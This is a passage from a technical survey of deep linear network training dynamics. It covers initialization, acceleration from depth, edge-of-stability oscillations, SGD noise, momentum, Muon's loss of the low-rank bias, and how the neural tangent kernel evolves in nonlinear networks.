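The next runs compared scaled random weights, orthogonal layers, and greedy pretraining, which was then a common way to prepare deep networks. Pretraining trains each layer in turn to reproduce the output of the layer below, before the network sees the real task. Learning time kept growing with depth for scaled random weights but not for orthogonal layers, and pretraining's learning times were indistinguishable from those of orthogonal layers. Both methods also learned faster than the aligned starts of the earlier runs, because their modes began near strength 1 instead of 0.001. At around six layers, a typical depth for large applications in 2013, their advantage over scaled random weights was modest.

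Pretraining aligns a linear network's weights with the principal components of the inputs, the directions in which the inputs vary most. This works only if those directions are also the right singular vectors of YXᵀ. Otherwise, the modes will mix when training on the real task begins. Saxe and colleagues checked that MNIST roughly meets this condition, then trained a network with five layers of neurons and 200 units per hidden layer. The pretrained network learned faster than one that started from small random weights, even counting the time spent on pretraining.

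Hu and colleagues later found the same contrast between Gaussian and orthogonal weights over a much larger range of widths (10 to 1,000) and depths (1 to 700). They used one synthetic data set and recorded the loss after 1,258 and 10,000 steps. A sharp boundary separated the networks that trained from those that did not. Its shape matched their theorems on how the required width grows, but the theorems contain unspecified constants, so they don't predict where the boundary lies.

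### The end-to-end rule on gas-sensor data

The end-to-end equation replaces a balanced deep network with a single matrix and a preconditioner. In 2018, Arora, Cohen and Hazan tested it on a public data set of 2,565 gas-sensor readings, where the task is to predict the concentration of ethanol from 128 features. They trained linear networks with two and three layers and compared them with one-layer models trained by the corresponding rule. They used a learning rate of 0.001 for all the models and drew the networks' initial weights from a Gaussian with standard deviation 0.01. Each network's loss curve nearly matched that of its one-layer counterpart, both for the squared loss and for a loss that averages the fourth power of the errors.

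These near-zero starts are not balanced in relative terms. With one hidden unit, the squared length of the first layer is about 0.013 and that of the second is about 0.0001, so their difference is almost as large as the first value. The formulas still agree with the experiments, which supports the argument that near-zero starts are balanced enough in practice.

Hidden width made little difference, as the equation implies for balanced layers. Networks with one unit per hidden layer converged about as fast as networks with 100, though a three-layer network has 130 weights at the smaller width and 22,900 at the larger. The test covers only one data set with a single output, where W has one singular value, so it can't show whether the rule is equally accurate when several modes compete.

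### How large the initial weights can be

The convergence theorem of Arora and colleagues requires nearly balanced layers and a deficiency margin. In their 2019 paper, they tested random initializations that may violate one of these conditions. They whitened the same gas-sensor data and trained networks with 32 units per hidden layer, varying the standard deviation of the initial weights. For each value, they searched for the best learning rate, then counted the steps until the loss was within 10⁻⁵ of its minimum.

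With three layers, training converged within a few hundred steps for a range of standard deviations and was orders of magnitude slower on either side of that range. With eight layers, the range shrank to a narrow band, and many runs outside it had not converged after a million steps.

Arora and colleagues suggest that the band narrows because the size of W depends exponentially on depth. In these networks, the root-mean-square length of the initial W is about 360s³ with three layers and 2,100,000s⁸ with eight, where s is the standard deviation of the weights. Doubling s therefore multiplies the length by 8 with three layers and by 256 with eight. The length stays between 0.01 and 1 over a 4.6-fold range of s with three layers, but only a 1.8-fold range with eight.

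When they drew W directly and split it evenly among the layers, both networks converged quickly at almost every standard deviation they tried. With this method, s sets the size of W regardless of depth, and the layers are exactly balanced from the start. The experiment changes both the balance and the size of W, so it doesn't show how much each contributes to the improvement.

The researchers also tracked the balance of a three-layer network during training, with s = 0.001. The differences W_{j+1}ᵀW_{j+1} − W_jW_jᵀ stayed small relative to the matrices W_jW_jᵀ, so finite steps caused negligible drift in this run.

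### Whether depth speeds up training

Saxe and colleagues concluded that depth slows training by a limited amount, while Arora, Cohen and Hazan's paper has "implicit acceleration" in its title. Accounting for the learning rate and the loss resolves much of this conflict.

In the gas-sensor runs with a common learning rate of 0.001, the deeper networks converged faster. Arora, Cohen and Hazan warned that this was not evidence of acceleration, since K grows with depth and a fixed rate may be too small for the one-layer model. They therefore searched for each model's best rate between 0.00001 and 0.5. At those rates, depth slowed training slightly with squared loss but sped it up considerably with fourth-power loss. In the balanced runs of 2019, which used squared loss and tuned rates, three layers were also slightly faster than eight.

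The eigenvalues of K explain the result for squared loss. On whitened data with one output, the eigenvalue along w is N times as large as the others. This larger eigenvalue limits the learning rate, which slows the reduction of errors in the other directions. At the best fixed rate, each step leaves up to a third of the remaining error with two layers and up to half with three. With one layer, all the eigenvalues are equal, and a single step with η = 1 removes the whole error.

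The fourth-power loss is different because its curvature vanishes as the error does. Arora, Cohen and Hazan explain this with two examples whose inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1) and whose targets y₁ and y₂ are very unequal. Let Δ be the error on one example. One step of gradient descent on a one-layer model changes it to

Δ(1 − ηΔ²).

The larger error, which starts near y₁, diverges unless the learning rate η is below 2/y₁². The smaller error shrinks very slowly because the same rate applies to it. If y₁ = 1,000 and y₂ = 1, η must be below 0.000002.

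In a two-layer network, the end-to-end gradient is multiplied by ‖w‖, which is small at the start and grows to about 1,000 as the network fits the first example. The early steps are therefore small enough to be stable, and the later ones are large enough to reduce the error on the second example. With a suitable initialization whose first weight is about 0.1, that error eventually shrinks as if the learning rate were 0.005, which is 2,500 times the one-layer limit. Training on the first example remains stable because its error, and with it the curvature, is almost zero by then.

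This comparison uses fixed learning rates. A one-layer model could use the same slack if its rate could rise: with η = 1/y₁² for one step and 1/y₂² for the next, it solves this problem almost exactly in two steps. Depth thus supplies a useful schedule automatically, but it doesn't make the problem easier than a well-chosen schedule would. Arora, Cohen and Hazan also compared their three-layer network with one-layer models trained by three methods that adapt the learning rate. The network was faster than AdaGrad and AdaDelta but considerably slower than Adam.

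Adding layers did not always speed up training. On the fourth-power loss, a four-layer network that started near zero made no visible progress for about 65,000 steps, and an eight-layer one had still made none after 100,000. With one unit per hidden layer, the root-mean-square length of the initial W is about 10⁻⁷ at depth four and 10⁻¹⁵ at depth eight, so K is almost zero. After 1 was added to the diagonal entries of every layer, both networks made progress immediately and were faster than the one-layer model.

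### Hard tasks and the exponent of the loss

Work in 2025 reopened the question of acceleration under squared loss by studying tasks with a very wide range of input variances. On such tasks the loss often falls as a power of training time t. If the inputs have variance i^(−a) along direction i and the target weight in that direction is i^(−b), a one-layer model's loss falls roughly as t^(−q), where q = (a + 2b − 1)/a. A task with q below 1 is hard because much of what the network must learn lies along directions in which the inputs barely vary.

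Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Deep Linear Network Training Dynamics from Random Initialization*, predicted that on hard tasks the exponent improves from q to 2q/(1 + q) with two layers and does not change with further layers. They used dynamical mean-field theory, which replaces the individual weights of a large random network with equations for their average correlations over time. The theory needs neither whitened inputs nor balanced layers. It tracked simulated networks with five weight matrices on power-law data, and it became accurate at widths and batch sizes of only about 16. Solving the equations for long runs takes a lot of computation because they involve every pair of time steps.

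Watanabe, Karakida and Teramae (2026) later followed the growth of K more closely in *Depth Improves Training-Time Scaling for Difficult Tasks in Deep Linear Networks* and reached a different answer for three or more layers. With near-balanced layers and one output, depth multiplies the gradient by a factor of order ‖w‖^(2−2/N). Let τ be the integral of this factor over training time. In a one-layer network, τ equals the training time t.

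At any depth, the network has learned the directions whose variance is above roughly 1/τ, so the loss falls as τ^(−q). On a hard task, the length of w keeps growing as the network learns weaker directions, and ‖w‖² grows as τ^(1−q). The factor therefore grows too, and τ increases faster than t. Solving for τ gives a loss that falls as

t^(−qN/(1 + q(N−1))).

For q = 0.5, the two analyses predict these exponents:

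| Layers | Bordelon and Pehlevan | Watanabe and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.80 |

Watanabe and colleagues trace the disagreement to Bordelon and Pehlevan's general-depth argument, which uses the two-layer rule for how fast K grows. In deeper networks, each layer's term in K contains a product of several other layers, so K grows faster. Watanabe and colleagues add that the two analyses concern different settings and are not directly comparable. On easy tasks, with q above 1, ‖w‖ stays bounded and both analyses give the exponent q at every depth.

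The simulations support the newer formula. Watanabe and colleagues trained networks with one to four layers, 2,048 inputs and hidden layers of the same width. Greater depth made the loss fall more steeply only when q was below 1. For standard random weights, they varied the input dimension from 128 to 8,192 on a task with q = 0.4. The fitted exponents moved toward the predicted values as the dimension grew, but more slowly in deeper networks. The full benefit of many layers may therefore be hard to see at realistic sizes.

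Another regression task used CIFAR-5M, a set of about five million small color images, and the network had to tell airplanes from everything else. The measured q was about 0.48, so the predicted exponents are 0.48, 0.65, 0.73 and 0.79 for one to four layers. The loss fell more steeply in the deeper networks, and the loss curves nearly coincided when plotted against τ. These curves come from one random start per depth.

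When the initial weights are small, time in the formula is counted from the end of the slow escape from the origin, so a deep network with the better exponent can still be behind for a long time.

The result also concerns gradient flow, which has no maximum step size. Gradient descent is stable only if the learning rate η is below 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue of K. That eigenvalue is at least λ₁‖w‖^(2−2/N), where λ₁ is the largest input variance, so one stable step can raise τ by at most 2/λ₁ at any depth. A one-layer network can take steps of almost that size from the beginning. Since the loss depends on τ in the same way at every depth, the number of steps at the largest stable learning rate follows the one-layer power law, and depth can't improve the exponent.

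The CIFAR-5M runs used a learning rate of 0.002 at every depth, on inputs scaled so that λ₁ = 1. A one-layer network would have been stable at any rate below 2, which is a thousand times higher. The steeper curves confirm the predicted growth of K, but they don't show that a deep network reaches a given loss in fewer steps than a well-tuned shallow one. So for squared loss, the 2018 finding with tuned rates still holds, even on hard tasks. Depth helps when the learning rate is fixed well below the shallow network's limit, or when the loss flattens near its minimum and the learning rate can't be raised to compensate.

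## Large steps, noisy gradients and other optimizers

The equation d vec(R)/dt = −K vec(R) is exact only for infinitely small steps along the exact gradient. Practical training takes larger steps, estimates the gradient from a few examples at a time, and often changes it before applying it. K still helps explain each case, although with some optimizers it no longer multiplies the residual.

### The largest stable step

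The Hessian of the squared loss is the sum of two terms. The first is JᵀJ, where J holds the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights, and the second is the second derivatives of the outputs weighted by the residual R. The second term vanishes at zero error. In a linear network it also vanishes at the best fit when some error remains, because it depends on R only through RXᵀ, which is zero there. In both cases the Hessian is JᵀJ, so its nonzero eigenvalues are those of K.

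The limit on the learning rate is therefore 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue of K, as for one layer, except that K must now be evaluated at the solution. Theorists call the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian the sharpness.

With whitened data and N balanced layers, the sharpness at the solution is Ns^(2−2/N), where s is the largest target strength. For s = 2, the sharpness is 1 with one layer, 4 with two and 7.56 with three. The learning rate has to stay below 2 divided by the sharpness, so the limits are 2, 0.5 and about 0.26. With ten layers the limit is about 0.06.

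Unbalanced solutions have lower step-size limits. Ghosh, Kwon and colleagues prove in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Linear Networks Beyond the Edge of Stability* (2025) that no solution is flatter than the balanced one. With two scalar weights, this is because K = w₁² + w₂² is smallest for a given product when the weights have equal size. Weights of 4 and 0.5 also multiply to 2, but give K = 16.25 and a limit of 0.12. At η = 0.3, gradient descent can settle at the balanced solution but not at this one.

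### What happens beyond the limit

A one-layer network diverges when the step size is above its limit, because K is constant and the error grows by the same factor at every step. In a deeper network, K changes with the weights, which can stop the growth.

With two scalar weights that start equal, a target of 2 and η = 0.55, the step size is slightly above the limit of 0.5. Near the target K is 4, and the first-order update multiplies the error by 1 − 0.55 × 4 = −1.2, so a small error changes sign and grows by 20 percent at each step. But K is twice the output, so the factor depends on which side of the target the output is on. The output ends up alternating between 1.33 and 2.49. At 1.33, K is 2.65 and the first-order factor is −0.46. At 2.49, K is 4.98 and the factor is −1.74. The higher-order term E adds another 0.18 to the output at each step, which keeps the cycle going.

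When the learning rate exceeds about 0.62, the output cycles through four values. The output cycles through eight as the rate increases further, and eventually it never repeats. Above a rate of 1 it diverges. Ghosh and colleagues plotted a similar progression, from repeated doubling of the cycle length to chaos, for a three-layer network.

In many neural networks, the sharpness rises during training until it reaches 2/η and then hovers there. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues named this pattern the edge of stability in 2021. A deep linear network that starts from small balanced weights reaches 2/η only if Ns^(2−2/N) exceeds it, where s is the strength of the network's strongest mode. In the experiments of Ghosh and colleagues, the sharpness of networks with weaker targets levelled off below 2/η, and these networks never oscillated.

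### Which modes oscillate

Each mode has its own limit, 2/(Ns^(2−2/N)), which is lower for stronger modes. Ghosh and colleagues prove that if the learning rate lies between the limits of mode p and mode p + 1, the p strongest singular values of W alternate between two values, one below the target and one above it. The others stay at their targets. The theorem also caps the learning rate, and it assumes that:

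- the data are whitened and all the layers are square;
- the target strengths are all different;
- the singular vectors of the layers are already aligned with the target;
- the layers are already balanced.

Large steps help bring about the last condition. With two scalar weights, one step of gradient descent multiplies the imbalance w₂² − w₁² by exactly 1 − η²R². If training converges, R soon becomes tiny, so the imbalance stops shrinking before it reaches zero. If the output keeps oscillating, R never vanishes, so the imbalance decays to zero. In the example with target 2, the imbalance falls by 20 percent every two steps.

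For deeper networks, Ghosh and colleagues prove that the imbalance decreases when the last layer starts at zero and the others at a small multiple of the identity. In their example with two weights and a target of 5, the learning-rate limit is 0.2. At η = 0.1997 the weights oscillated for a while and then settled at an unbalanced solution, but at η = 0.2010 they became fully balanced. This suggests starting with a large learning rate, which moves the weights toward flatter solutions, and lowering it later so that they can settle.

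The main experiment used a three-layer network and a 50 × 50 target with strengths 10, 9.5 and 9. The learning-rate limits for the three modes are 0.0309, 0.0331 and 0.0356. As the theorem predicts, one, two or three singular values kept oscillating, depending on how many limits the learning rate exceeded, and the oscillations grew with the learning rate. The second singular value also oscillated briefly when only the first should have. Ghosh and colleagues attribute this to the early part of training, when the layers were still unbalanced and the nearby solutions were sharper.

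In an aligned, balanced two-layer network, a mode of strength s starts to oscillate at step size η = 1/s and diverges at η = 2/s. Two modes can therefore oscillate together only if the stronger is less than twice as strong as the weaker, and few tasks have strengths this close. With strengths 3 and 1, the strong mode diverges at η ≈ 0.67, before the weak one would start to oscillate at η = 1.

The theorem also depends on the alignment assumption. K has eigenvalues for directions that mix two modes. For modes of strength 10 and 9.5, the mixed eigenvalue is 62.5, between the modes' own eigenvalues of 64.6 and 60.4. An exactly aligned network never moves along such a direction, so the theorem rules out oscillations there. It doesn't show that a slightly misaligned network would return to alignment, and Ghosh and colleagues leave this to future work. In one of their tests, a network that started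 from random orthogonal layers did align during training. In another, the initial weights were too large for the balancing proof and the layers stayed unbalanced, but the singular values oscillated with the same amplitude as before.

### Noise from small batches

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient at each step from a batch of b randomly chosen examples. The estimate is right on average but varies from batch to batch. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (Corlouer, Semler and colleagues, 2026) works out how this noise affects each mode, assuming whitened Gaussian inputs, new examples at every step, and weights that stay balanced and aligned throughout training.

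Let k = Nσ^(2−2/N) be the eigenvalue of K for a mode, and let q be the standard deviation of any random noise in the targets, known as label noise. Apart from a small extra drift that the noise causes, the learned strength follows

dσ = k(s − σ) dt + √D dB, with D = (η/b) k² (2(s − σ)² + q²).

B is Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk. The first term is the usual mode equation. D measures the noise strength, which grows with the learning rate and shrinks with the batch size. K amplifies the noise along a mode just as it amplifies the correction, so k appears squared in the variance.

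Without label noise, √D is the mode's speed k(s − σ) multiplied by √(2η/b). The noise is therefore greatest when the mode is growing fastest, at σ = 0.5s with two layers and σ = 0.6s with four. It is almost zero on the plateau and once the network has learned the mode. Corlouer and colleagues suggest using the peak to predict when the network will finish learning a mode. Label noise moves the peak later. In a two-layer network, the peak is at σ = 0.75s when q = s/2, and with noisier labels D keeps growing until the network has learned the mode. In the lazy regime k is constant, so the noise is greatest at the start and falls with the error.

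Because this noise is proportional to the speed, it mainly makes a mode learn earlier or later than it would without noise. With η = 0.005 and one example per batch, the typical timing error after time t is about 0.1√t. In a two-layer network with σ₀ = 0.001, a mode of strength 1 reaches half its target at t = 3.45, when the timing error is about 0.2. A mode of strength 3 reaches half its target 2.1 time units earlier, so the error is too small to change the order in which the two modes are learned.

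Corlouer and colleagues trained networks with 12 × 12 layers and these settings on a task with strengths 1, 0.7 and 0.4. The networks learned the strong modes first, as with exact gradients, and the noise along each mode peaked before the network had fully learned that mode. The continuous model was much less accurate about timing. In one comparison, SGD took about 200 units of time to learn all the modes, while a simulation of the continuous model took about 30.

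### Where noisy training ends

If the labels are noise-free, the gradient noise disappears along with the error. Each learned strength then converges to its target exactly, as it does under gradient flow. If the labels are noisy, σ keeps fluctuating around s. Its distribution is roughly Gaussian, with a mean slightly above s and a variance of about

(ηq²/2b) · Ns^(2−2/N).

The eigenvalue of K that limits the step size also determines how much a network trained with noisy gradients keeps fluctuating. With s = 1, η = 0.005, b = 1 and q² = 0.1, the standard deviation of the fluctuations is about 0.022 with two layers and 0.032 with four.

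Histograms of the strongest mode at the end of training agreed with both predictions. SGD concentrated at the target when the labels were clean and spread out in a bell shape when they were noisy. A simulation of the continuous model with clean labels had a wider spread than SGD. The spread narrowed when Corlouer and colleagues used finer time steps in the simulation, which suggests that most of it was numerical error.

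SGD doesn't preserve the assumptions exactly, since the gradient from a single example generally mixes modes. Corlouer and colleagues therefore also started from small random weights that were neither balanced nor aligned. The mixing stayed small for most of training, except for a few brief peaks while the network was learning a mode. The imbalance became smaller relative to the weights, but only because the weights grew. The formula for D still had roughly the right shape, and the measured peaks scaled linearly with η and with 1/b, as it predicts. A network with hidden layers twice as wide as its input gave similar results.

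### Momentum

Momentum adds a fraction β of the previous change to each update:

W_j(t+1) = W_j(t) − ηG_j(t) + β(W_j(t) − W_j(t−1)).

To first order, the residual then depends on its last two values:

vec(R(t+1)) ≈ ((1+β)I − ηK(t)) vec(R(t)) − β vec(R(t−1)).

Suppose K is constant, and take the component of the error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ. If ηλ lies between (1−√β)² and (1+√β)², the component eventually shrinks by a factor of √β per step, whatever λ is. For every direction to converge at this rate, ηλ must lie in this range for every eigenvalue of K. If κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue, the best choice of η and β gives a factor of 1 − 2/(√κ+1) per step, compared with 1 − 2/(κ+1) for plain gradient descent. With κ = 100, the factors are 0.82 and 0.98, and reducing the error a thousandfold takes about 35 steps instead of 345.

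In the one-layer example with eigenvalues 4 and 1, plain gradient descent with the best step size leaves about 0.006 of each error after ten steps. With η = 0.44 and β = 0.11, momentum leaves about 0.0002 of one error and 0.0001 of the other. Momentum also raises the stability limit on η from 2/λ to 2(1+β)/λ.

The rate √β holds only in the long run. The matrix that takes one pair of residuals to the next isn't symmetric, so its powers can grow for a while before they shrink. K also drifts in a deep linear network, so a proof has to control both effects. Wang and colleagues derived a bound that holds at every step for a constant K, then treated the drift of K as a small disturbance. They proved that momentum speeds up the training of wide networks with orthogonal initial layers. The guaranteed factor per step improves from 1 − c/κ to 1 − c′/√κ, where κ now comes from the input data and c and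 c′ are constants. The required width doesn't depend on depth. They describe this as the first proof of such a speedup for a deep linear network. The proof relies on K staying close to its initial value, so it doesn't cover networks that start near zero.

### Muon and equal speeds

Muon, an optimizer that Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, changes the gradient much more than momentum does. If a layer's update matrix has singular value decomposition USVᵀ, Muon applies UVᵀ instead, which sets every nonzero singular value to 1. Developers have used it to train large language models, including DeepSeek-V4, because it is fast.

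Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, study spectral gradient descent, a simplified version of Muon that has no momentum and computes the decomposition exactly instead of approximating it. Building on work by Bhavya Vasudeva and colleagues, they solve the dynamics of a two-layer network with whitened inputs and aligned weights.

If both layers hold a mode with strength a, its learned strength is σ = a², and the gradient for each layer along the mode has size a(s − σ). Gradient flow changes a at this speed, so a mode that starts near zero or has a small target grows slowly. Spectral gradient descent keeps only the sign of the gradient, so every a grows at speed 1 until its mode reaches the target. Starting from zero,

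σ(t) = min(t², s).

The network takes time √s to learn a mode of strength s, so it finishes weak modes first. With two modes of strengths 3 and 1, the learned strengths stay equal until t = 1, when the network finishes the weak mode. It finishes the strong one at t = 1.73. There is no plateau at the start, because the size of the update doesn't depend on the size of the gradient. Under gradient flow, there is a plateau, and the time to learn a mode is roughly proportional to 1/s, so strong modes finish first.

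In this case the residual equation no longer holds. The mode equation becomes dσ/dt = 2√σ until σ reaches s, so the speed no longer depends on the size of the error. It still depends on K, because 2√σ = √(2k), where k = 2σ is the mode's eigenvalue.

Each step changes both layers by η, however small the remaining error is, so near the target it moves σ by about 2η√s. With a fixed learning rate, σ therefore keeps jumping back and forth across the target at any η, not only above a threshold. Dragutinović and colleagues observed these oscillations, and momentum did not remove them.

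### The lost bias toward simple solutions

Gradient flow from small weights adds one mode at a time, so W has low rank for much of training. Spectral gradient descent grows all the modes together. If the modes have strengths 3, 2 and 1, the singular values of W under spectral gradient descent pass through (1, 1, 1) and (2, 2, 1) on the way to (3, 2, 1), so W has full rank from the beginning. On whitened data both methods end at the same W, but when several solutions fit the training data equally well, they can end at different ones.

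Dragutinović and colleagues tested this by training a linear network to map four items to four vectors. The network had seven kinds of input, each encoding the items differently, seven kinds of output and one shared hidden layer. It trained on only 14 of the 49 pairings of input and output. Both SGD and spectral gradient descent fitted the training pairs perfectly. The network trained with SGD also gave the right answers for the other 35 pairings, and its hidden layer had a rank of about four, the minimum for the task. The network trained with spectral gradient descent failed on those pairings, and its hidden layer had a much higher rank. Under gradient descent, a solution that all the pairings share grows fastest because it receives gradient from all of them. Spectral gradient descent removes this advantage by making every direction grow at the same speed.

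A small transformer gave a similar result. It learned to count around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. After training with SGD, it could also count in steps of −2, which were not in its training data, but after training with Muon it did this poorly.

The bias toward strong modes isn't always useful. In another test, each training image was a handwritten digit with an extra pixel whose position also revealed the answer. When the pixel was faint, SGD relied mostly on the digit and did better than Muon on images without the pixel. When the pixel was bright, SGD favored it and Muon did better.

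### How batch noise can restore the order

The equal speeds depend on exact gradients, and *From Parallel to Sequential* (Jacobs and Burkholz, 2026) shows that noise can change them. Suppose a gradient component has the true value g, and the batch adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation τ. If g is much larger than τ, the sign is almost always right, and the average update has size 1. If g is much smaller, the sign is right only slightly more often than it is wrong, and the average update is about 0.8g/τ, which is proportional to the gradient. With strong noise, the average update of spectral gradient descent therefore depends on the size of the error, which it does not do with exact gradients.

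Jacobs and Burkholz assume that the variance of the noise is proportional to the loss. The noise then shrinks together with the error, so the approximation stays valid until the end of training. After a change of time scale, each mode of an N-layer network obeys

dσ/dt = σ^(1−1/N)(s − σ).

As N grows, this approaches the equation for gradient flow with two layers, up to a constant factor in time. The effect on the order of learning can be seen in two modes with strengths 3 and 1 that both start at 0.001. The table gives the time the weak mode takes to reach half its target, divided by the time the strong mode takes:

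| Training method | Weak mode's time ÷ strong mode's time |
|---|---|
| Gradient flow, two layers | 2.6 |
| Spectral, exact gradients, two layers | 0.57 |
| Spectral, strong noise, two layers | 1.7 |
| Spectral, strong noise, very many layers | 2.6 |

The argument also works for non-Gaussian noise, including symmetric distributions with infinite variance, because the sign limits the effect of any single extreme value. In matrix-factorization experiments, spectral gradient descent learned the modes at the same time with full batches and one after another with small batches. The separation was clearer than the theory predicts. Jacobs and Burkholz suspect this is because the theory assumes noise that is equally strong in all directions, whereas the noise from a real batch has low rank.

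Noise also changed which solution training found. Jacobs and Burkholz trained a 20-layer diagonal linear network, in which each input passes through its own chain of weights, to recover a target with five nonzero coefficients. With full batches, the sign-based method reached a low training loss but spread the weight over many coefficients. With small batches, or with artificial noise added to the full gradient, it recovered the five nonzero coefficients.

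Small batches don't always restore the bias. In the routing task with seven kinds of input and output, Dragutinović and colleagues also used batches, each with one example from every training pairing, and spectral gradient descent still failed on the unseen pairings. The theory applies only to aligned modes on whitened data, when the noise is large compared with the gradient.

The evidence from larger models is suggestive, but the size of the effect varies. Jacobs and Burkholz trained an image classifier on ImageNet with Muon, and smaller batches gave weight matrices with lower effective rank at every learning rate they tried. The effective rank of the product of the query and key matrices, which determines the attention weights, was about 42 percent higher with the largest batch than with the smallest. In a language model with 162 million parameters, quadrupling the batch size raised the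 total effective rank by only 0.6 percent, or 0.3 percent when the learning rate increased in proportion.

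## What carries over to nonlinear networks

Under squared loss and gradient flow, the residual equation d vec(R)/dt = −K vec(R), with K = JJᵀ, holds for any differentiable network, including convolutional networks and transformers. The bound set by the smallest eigenvalue of K also holds. For other losses, K multiplies the gradient of the loss with respect to the outputs (Zhou, Yang et al., 2025, *On the Cone Effect in the Learning Dynamics*). That gradient is the residual for squared loss, and the predicted probabilities minus the correct ones for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers.

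A nonlinear network has no end-to-end matrix, so it has no singular values whose learning curves could be derived exactly. The formula that builds K from products of layers also doesn't apply.

### What nonlinearity changes in K

Take a two-layer network with one output, hidden weights w_i, output weights a_i and activation function φ. The entry of K for inputs x and x′ is

Σ_i φ(w_i·x) φ(w_i·x′) + (x·x′) Σ_i a_i² φ′(w_i·x) φ′(w_i·x′).

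With φ(z) = z, this reduces to the two-layer formula for linear networks. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so its derivative φ′ is 1 when a hidden unit is active and 0 when it is not. Both sums then include only the units active on both examples.

A linear network can't fit two examples with inputs 1 and −1 that both have the target 1, because its outputs are always w and −w, and K multiplies the part of the error that both examples share by zero. A ReLU network with two hidden units can fit both. If the incoming weights are 1 and −1 and the outgoing weights are both 0.5, a different unit is active on each example. K is then 1.25 times the identity, and both errors start to shrink at rate 1.25.

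But if both incoming weights and both outgoing weights start positive, neither unit responds to the second example. That example's row of K is zero, so the network's output on it stays at 0 throughout training. The network fits the first example and stops at a loss of ½, although a loss of zero is possible. This is a local minimum that isn't global, which a linear network never has.

### Linear predictions tested on nonlinear networks

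In 2013 Saxe and colleagues repeated their simulation of seven modes with a nonlinear hidden layer. They used tanh(z), which is close to z for small z and levels off at 1 and −1. They trained the network on the same 32 items from small random weights, and measured each mode by projecting the correlation between the network's inputs and outputs onto the task's singular vectors. The tanh network learned the modes in the same order as the linear network, along S-shaped curves close to the linear ones.

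The tanh network left the range where tanh is nearly linear. A linear network with 32 hidden units ends training on this task with typical hidden activities of about 0.95, and tanh(0.95) is about 0.74. But most of the delay in learning occurs while the activities are tiny, when tanh and the identity barely differ. The task was also easy, since a linear network can fit any targets when each item has its own input unit.

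Arora, Cohen and Hazan tested in 2018 whether extra linear layers speed up the training of a nonlinear network. They took the convolutional network from TensorFlow's MNIST tutorial and replaced the matrix of each dense layer, which connects every input to every output, with a product of two matrices. This increases the number of parameters by about 15 percent and doesn't change what the network can compute. They reported that it sped up training by orders of magnitude.

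Part of the gain may come from a learning rate that was too small for the original network, as in the gas-sensor runs with a common learning rate, and we can't tell how much from one comparison on one data set. But depth helped linear networks trained on the fourth-power loss even at tuned rates, and the curvature of cross-entropy, like that of the fourth-power loss, goes to zero as the error does.

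Arora, Golowich and colleagues trained the fully connected ReLU network from the same tutorial with initial weights drawn at a range of scales, either separately for each layer or in balanced form. They measured the training loss after ten epochs, and the balanced starts had an advantage, as they did in linear networks. The theory of balanced starts doesn't cover ReLU networks, but part of it still holds. For each hidden unit, gradient flow conserves the squared length of the outgoing weights minus that of the incoming ones. These differences are the diagonal entries of W_{j+1}ᵀW_{j+1} − W_jW_jᵀ, whose other entries can change.

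### How K changes in practical networks

In 2020 Stanislav Fort and colleagues measured how fast K changes direction during training. Their kernel distance treats K at two moments as two long vectors and takes one minus the cosine of the angle between them. The distance between diag(1, 1) and diag(2, 1) is 0.05, and between diag(1, 1) and diag(2, 2) it is zero, so the measure ignores changes in overall size. It would therefore not register most of the change in K after silent alignment, when K grows by a factor of thousands without changing direction.

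Fort and colleagues found that K rotated quickly in the first few epochs and much more slowly afterwards. They also trained networks normally for a while and then switched to linearized training, which freezes J at its current value. This gave similar results to ordinary training with a small learning rate. They proposed that training has a rich phase followed by a lazy one.

Zhou and colleagues re-examined the second phase with standard image classifiers (ResNet-20, VGG-16 and LeNet) on MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs. In their main example, the fast phase lasted about the first 2,000 of 10,000 steps. After that, K kept moving, but not far. They measured its distance from its values at steps 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000, and each distance rose at first and then levelled off. They call this confinement the cone effect.

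The movement inside the cone matters for accuracy. Zhou and colleagues switched to linearized training at different steps and compared the networks at step 10,000. Test accuracy generally rose the later they switched, even well into the second phase. If that phase were fully lazy, the switching point within it would not have affected accuracy. They also report a counterexample in which K kept evolving and no two-phase pattern appeared, and they don't yet know what determines which case occurs.

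In very wide networks, K is supposed to stay constant during training, which makes training equivalent to kernel regression. Liu, Tai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks*, using ReLU networks 10,000 units wide. In each of 50 trials, they generated 1,000 data points from a random function whose covariance was the infinite-width kernel and trained on two thirds of them. On the remaining points, kernel regression had an average error of about 0.063 with either one or two hidden layers, while the networks had 0.207 with one and 0.192 with two.

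That mismatch is weaker evidence than it looks. The equivalence holds in the limit of infinite training time, and these networks trained for 3,000 and 6,000 epochs at a learning rate of 0.002, so they may not have learned the directions with small eigenvalues. The way the data were constructed also favored the kernel. In support of a fixed K, however, Simon and colleagues cite evidence that language models are fine-tuned in a nearly linearized regime, where a fixed K would be a good description.

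### Why training is faster than the worst case

The smallest eigenvalue of K is typically tiny for real data, so the worst-case bound on the error barely decreases during training. In *Label-NTK Alignments and A Tighter Convergence Bound in the NTK Regime*, Marreddy and Liu (2026) measured the components of the labels and the residual along the eigenvectors of K for a five-layer convolutional network and a five-layer fully connected network trained on CIFAR-10. Apart from the top few eigenvalues, the squared component of the labels along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ was proportional to λ². The squared component of the residual was proportional to λ. Both patterns persisted throughout training.

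Suppose K has eigenvalues 4, 1 and 0.01, and the squared components of the residual are in the same proportions. Ten steps with η = 0.2 reduce the loss to 0.4 percent of its initial value, but the worst-case bound guarantees only a fall to 96 percent. In an experiment with a convolutional network and 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the worst-case bound was nearly flat, while a formula that uses all the eigenvalues followed the measured loss.

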